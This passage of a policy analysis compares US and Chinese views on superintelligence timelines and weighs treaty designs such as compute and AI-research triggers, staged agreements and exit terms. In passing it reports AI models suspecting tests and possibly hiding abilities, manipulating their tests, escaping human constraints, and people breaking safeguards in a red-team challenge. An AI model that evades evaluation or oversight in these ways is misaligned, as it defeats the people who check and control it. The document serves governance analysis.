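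People inside American AI companies are much more specific. Smith quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Smith also quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. The AI company employees who signed July's letter to the government also thought full automation of AI research was close. On this evidence, the widest visible disagreement about timing is between American AI researchers and the US president.

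### What Beijing appears to believe

China's leaders talk about keeping AI under human control, but they have given no public date for superintelligence either. In a July 2026 speech, Xi said AI innovation had entered an unprecedentedly active period that brought both huge opportunities and challenges for governance, and he asked countries to strengthen their awareness of risk. He could have said this whether he expected superintelligence in 2028 or never.

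The most candid official text appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

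Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence, which doesn't necessarily involve recursive self-improvement.

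The passage was probably deliberate, since the journal's website repeated it on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The passage also went further than a July article on the same site, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026) ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which treated loss of control as a real risk but cited only foreigners for the alarming forecasts. These were Elon Musk's prediction that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030 and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of complete loss of control. Zhong Yan firmly rejected giving up AI development and blamed American policy for neglecting safety.

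Qing Yuan's advice suggests a long timeline. The essay recommends that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and it describes global governance as long-term work. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within two years would probably not recommend starting there. But the essay says that agreeing on a single technical standard often takes years while AI changes daily, so the gradual plan may reflect what the journal considers politically possible.

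China's official AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to a summary of Thorbecke's column in The Korea Times. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026) reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Any government that takes AI seriously would want such a law, so the announcement is weak evidence of when officials expect superintelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

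The two governments may disagree more about which risk matters than about when it will arrive. Kevin Allison, one of the CEPA fellows, thinks Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. According to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Emily Otto, also at CEPA, still sees common ground on the problem of control, because either country would frantically try to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction.

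Chinese companies are openly interested in recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general concept "a very plain idea", according to a post by jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they might accept a narrow ban on superintelligence because they would think they were giving up little, while resisting any limit on the AI they expect to be useful.

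Chinese experts disagree with one another, much as Americans do. In an interview with the Party's newspaper, People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the scientist Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush towards superintelligence. He also said that making superintelligence safe would require global cooperation. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that huge investment in AI has produced few productivity gains outside the technology sector.

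### Is China aiming for AGI or for adoption?

China's published AI plans mostly concern adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that set targets for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents: above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government could meet these targets for AI use in factories, offices and homes without building AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to superintelligence.

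Other researchers think adoption may be China's route to AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology described plans to deploy AI throughout the city, where it would learn from the physical world and possibly become general. American companies are instead training ever larger language models, and someone who looked only for a Chinese copy of that work could miss what is happening in Wuhan.

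The two findings are compatible if China wants useful AI now and would welcome AGI later. But all this evidence dates from 2025, before the incidents and speeches of 2026, and Beijing's priorities may have changed since.

### How much do public statements reveal?

Public statements are weak evidence of what a government believes, especially when it risks nothing by making them. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new name for AI and respects it. That was a courtesy to a president whom Xi had just visited, and is no evidence of how soon China expects advanced AI.

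Outsiders also have few ways to check Chinese statements against private discussions. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, published in the CIA's journal, Victor (2024) wrote that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. American politics is far more open, but Trump's remarks show that openness doesn't guarantee a clear forecast.

A statement is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. The *Qiushi* essay partly meets this test, because the Party journal published its warning two months after Beijing had dismissed similar foreign warnings as fearmongering. But the essay also served Beijing's interests by using the danger to argue for institutions that China supports and against American export controls. Coxon's decision to give up his job is stronger evidence of sincerity, though sincerity doesn't make his forecast right.

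Spending and policy can reveal more than speeches about when a government expects superintelligence, but they are often ambiguous too. A government that builds enormous data centres may expect superintelligence soon, or may want to sell AI services. A decision would be most informative if it made sense on only one timeline, such as sacrificing years of economic growth to finish a single project by 2028. Neither government has publicly done anything like that.

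A frightening forecast from an AI company can also advertise its product. Ding recounts that after Anthropic restricted access to a model that had found serious software flaws, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". Coxon disagrees, saying that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and that he has heard the same people express fear in private.

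## Can an agreement work without a shared forecast?

Governments that disagree about when superintelligence will arrive might still agree on what to do if it comes close. They can write a trigger into a treaty, a condition that brings stricter duties into force once AI meets it. A government that expects superintelligence soon gets a promise of limits, while one that doubts it can sign believing the limits will never take effect. Governments can also begin with mild duties and add to them, prepare a strict agreement without signing it, or sign one for a fixed term.

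### Limits that wait for a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would include at least the United States and China. Its first trigger is a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. Above that threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. Government AI safety institutes would have access to the model's inner workings and would test it at intervals during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development paused.

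The treaty therefore has one trigger that is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and another that tracks danger more closely but depends on judgement. Even the first is contentious, because the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms would also make any threshold outdated, so one proposal has governments meet at least once a year to revise it, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months.

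The institutes would base their judgement on tests that can't yet prove a model safe, as Britain's own institute has said. The tests can't easily prove a model dangerous either. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would clearly convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI lets non-experts make a weapon. Such a trial could settle the argument if progress was slow, but in a fast takeoff developers would have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

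Miotti and a co-author would require developers to show that their models are safe. Scholefield and colleagues lean the same way when they write that the institutes should be convinced, but they require a pause only when an institute decides that the risk is unacceptable. They leave unclear what happens when an institute is unsure, which may be the usual case.

### Agreeing on when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI may advance. She wants them to agree on several warning signs instead of one threshold. The signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate its tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If they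 showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, companies would have to slow or pause specified work before AI gained that ability.

Wagman doesn't think an agreement requires trust. The two governments need only agree that neither wants to lose control of AI, and make the chance of being caught cheating high enough, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

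A company would find it harder to disguise several signs than one, but its government would also have more to argue about. The hardest part is comparing how fast dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them are improving. There is no common scale for this, so a government that expects slow progress could look at the same evidence as its rival and see no reason to slow down.

### One trigger from measurement to limit

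Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable models once AI leads half of the research and development at any top AI company.

Companies currently measure the pace of their own AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for AI-led research, human oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check them. A treaty would need evaluators in Chinese companies too, and the American and Chinese governments would each have to believe reports from inside the other country's companies.

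They would also have to agree on what "leads" means. Anthropic's AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). A company that wanted to keep its figure below half might have a person approve each experiment and change little else.

Other measures of the same work give very different impressions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If the trigger were a doubling of research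 speed, a rival could cite the increase in code to argue that Anthropic had met it, while Anthropic could cite its August judgment to argue that it hadn't.

Testing the models might not resolve the dispute. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by the institute's directors in November, warns about this kind of evidence. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could hide the ability that should set off the trigger. Records of who did which research are less vulnerable to this problem, unless AI agents keep those records.

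The superintelligence treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires a government accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the draft sets no deadline for the ruling that follows if the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser. At the four-month doubling time given earlier, the length of the tasks AI can complete would nearly triple during a six-month dispute and grow eightfold during a year-long one.

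We assume that up to three months pass before the evaluators' next report shows that AI has met the trigger, and that governments need another four months after the dispute ends to bring chips under inspection, roughly the 120 days in Scher and colleagues' draft. The table shows how many months of takeoff would remain when the limit took effect.

| Length of dispute | 18-month takeoff, trigger met on the first day | 18-month takeoff, trigger met a third of the way through | 5-year takeoff, trigger met on the first day | 5-year takeoff, trigger met a third of the way through |
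|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 11 | 5 | 53 | 33 |
| 2 months | 9 | 3 | 51 | 31 |
| 6 months | 5 | Too late | 47 | 27 |
| 12 months | Too late | Too late | 41 | 21 |

In a five-year takeoff, governments could argue for a year about a late trigger and still have 21 months left, but in an 18-month takeoff, a six-month argument about the same trigger would leave no time. Even a limit that starts with three months left could be useful, because half of AI's gain in ability may come in those months, but any further delay would greatly reduce its value.

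Preparation helps most in the short takeoff. If inspectors were already watching the chips, governments could skip most of the last four months. A six-month dispute over the late trigger would then leave about three months instead of none.

If the limit starts only after a ruling, a government that wants to keep going has an incentive to prolong the dispute. The treaty could remove that incentive by starting the limit as soon as either government presents credible evidence, and ending it if the evaluators reject that evidence. This would work much better in a fast takeoff. But a country that is behind might raise a false alarm to stop the leader, even though its own companies would have to stop too.

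### When AI has already met the trigger

A government that expects a fast takeoff will want an earlier trigger, to leave time for these steps. But if the United States and China had set the trigger at a quarter of research instead of half, Anthropic would have met it in August 2026.

A threshold of half might also be reached too early. Faisal reports that the share was below 1% in February. If it kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach half around February 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve common when a new technology spreads, it would get there by October 2026. Two data points from one company aren't enough to tell which path is right, but on either one the share would probably reach half before there was a treaty, so the limit would apply from the treaty's first day.

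The same is true of computing thresholds. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations in training, which exceeds three of the four main thresholds in Scholefield and colleagues' review. Under their own treaty, crossing the threshold would lead to audits, so a low threshold would not be very burdensome. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations.

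A cautious trigger for a halt removes the sceptic's main reason to sign, which was that the limit would probably never start. Governments that disagree about dates will then disagree about where to set the trigger. Attaching light duties to early triggers and heavier ones to later triggers can reduce this disagreement. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ calculations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Each government would still have to accept the last step without knowing when it would come.

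### Beginning with the cheap parts

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages by which the United States and China might reach their treaty, though they call the path hypothetical and don't recommend it over others.

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration on AI, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Their governments start tracking chips and researching inspection methods.
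2. They open secure channels, tell each other in advance about large training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them.
3. They negotiate limits and test the inspections.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it carefully.

The first two stages would be useful whether superintelligence was three years away or thirty. Suppose each of the first three stages takes a year and the average wait for dangerous AI is three years. Under the exponential model used earlier, the chance of completing the first stage before dangerous AI arrives is 72%, falling to 51% for the second and 37% for the third. If dangerous AI arrived quickly, governments would still have better information about each other, but no limit on AI. The plan also doesn't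 require them to move from the second stage to the third. By late 2026 the United States and China had announced a channel but had published no plan to exchange reports on training runs.

Governments can do some of the work for the later stages without an agreement. Scher and colleagues want them to map the world's AI chips, fund trial inspections and avoid building secret data centres. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They also want companies to report harm from AI, which could build support for a treaty.

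An agreement drafted in advance goes out of date unless somebody updates it. At the pace of algorithmic progress given earlier, a training limit that took effect three years after it was written would allow models that would have needed 27 times the permitted computing power when it was written. Drafters could leave the numbers blank until signature and let a technical body update them afterwards. Scher and colleagues' draft lets such a body change the numbers, subject to a veto by the governing council. It also has governments review the whole treaty every three years, which is longer than many of the takeoffs that forecasters consider possible.

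### Who can keep the limits in place?

A sceptical government may accept limits more readily if it knows how they will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight earlier agreements, including the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None specified what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

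Finke compared seven ways to relax or end a limit on training. The criteria included accuracy (how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop), sovereignty (how much freedom a country keeps to change its mind) and precedent (how well similar conditions have worked before).

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
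| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

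These are one researcher's judgements, and some of the high marks come with a serious weakness. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an AI incident on purpose. A quiet period under the limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without them. If a particular country had to join the global project before the limits could end, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

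Progress in preparedness comes closest to what governments need to know, but they could easily conclude too soon that they are prepared. Finke describes a set of tests in which people spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no one got past them in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, which began with research. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, the restrictions would come first, and the parties would then work out the conditions for relaxing them.

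When governments with different forecasts deadlock, the agreement's rules determine which of them gets its way. Under Finke's plan, a government that expects slow progress can let the limit end after five years by refusing every proposed condition and extension. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and its council can relax the limits only by consensus, so a government that expects danger can keep them in place.

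Withdrawal rules differ for the same reason. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice so that it could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. They found no clear precedent for that demand, and a powerful country that had decided to race would be unlikely to obey it.

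A known end date also encourages companies to prepare for it. At the growth rate in Gan's model, they could have about a thousand times as much computing power when a five-year agreement ended, unless the agreement also limited chip production.

### Principles before law

Britain hopes to start with principles that countries can accept whatever their forecasts. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was already planning to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He set out the agreement's proposed content on 30 November, days after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry that he thought AI tools had made possible.

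The proposed Manchester Compact has four parts, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

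A government could accept these principles without making a forecast, but it could also accept them without changing anything it does. They include no trigger and don't say what a country must do if its developers can't control their AI. Developers may already be in that position. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

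The compact could still make a later treaty easier. Incident reports and independent checks would supply the evidence needed for a trigger. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December. If these included a common definition of AI-led research, governments would have one less thing to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed broad framework treaties for AI. Researchers who favour these treaties recommend listing the detailed agreements to follow, with dates for negotiating them, and a similar list would strengthen the compact.

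According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If an 18-month takeoff began in January 2027, leaders would adopt AI principles at the summit with less than eight months of it left. If the takeoff lasted five years, they would have about four years to turn the principles into law. Burnham also needs Trump, who has rejected global control of AI, to agree to at least the wording.

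### Too early or too late

If governments limit AI long before it becomes dangerous, people lose benefits for no gain in safety. Suppose unrestricted AI would have raised economic growth from 2% to 3% a year. After five years of limits, the economy would be about 5% smaller than it would have been without them, and some patients would have missed better treatments. The loss would be smaller if people could keep improving the products they build on existing models.

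A regime adopted too early can also be hard to undo. Any party with a veto can block a change, and Finke warns that some people may work to keep an agreement in force after AI has become safe to develop.

If the regime comes too late, it may fail to prevent an irreversible disaster. Even a shorter delay will make inspectors' jobs harder. The AI Security Institute's letter warned that AI could take over more of its own development, and speed it up, while people became less able to monitor it.

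A rough calculation compares the two errors. Suppose that limits always work, and that a year of them costs C. If dangerous AI arrives before the limits do, the loss is D. With an average wait of M years, starting a year earlier is worthwhile if

D × (1 − exp(−1/M)) > C.

D has to be at least 3.5 times C for an average wait of three years, 10.5 times for ten years and 30.5 times for thirty years. These figures double if the limits would work only half the time. A government that expects a thirty-year wait could therefore still favour limits now if it thought the disaster would be much worse than losing thirty years of AI's benefits. One that saw the danger as a bad but recoverable accident might prefer to wait even if it expected AI in three years.

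Triggers make acting too early less harmful, because governments mainly fund measurement and inspections until AI meets the condition. They also make acting too late more likely, because governments need months to notice that the condition has been met, argue about it and respond. This tradeoff is good in a five-year takeoff but bad in an 18-month one, unless inspections are already running and disputes end quickly.

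Governments would also find it much harder to recognise that they had limited AI unnecessarily than that they had limited it too little. If they limited AI and no disaster followed, some would conclude that the limits had worked and others that they had never been needed, and the absence of a disaster would not show who was right.
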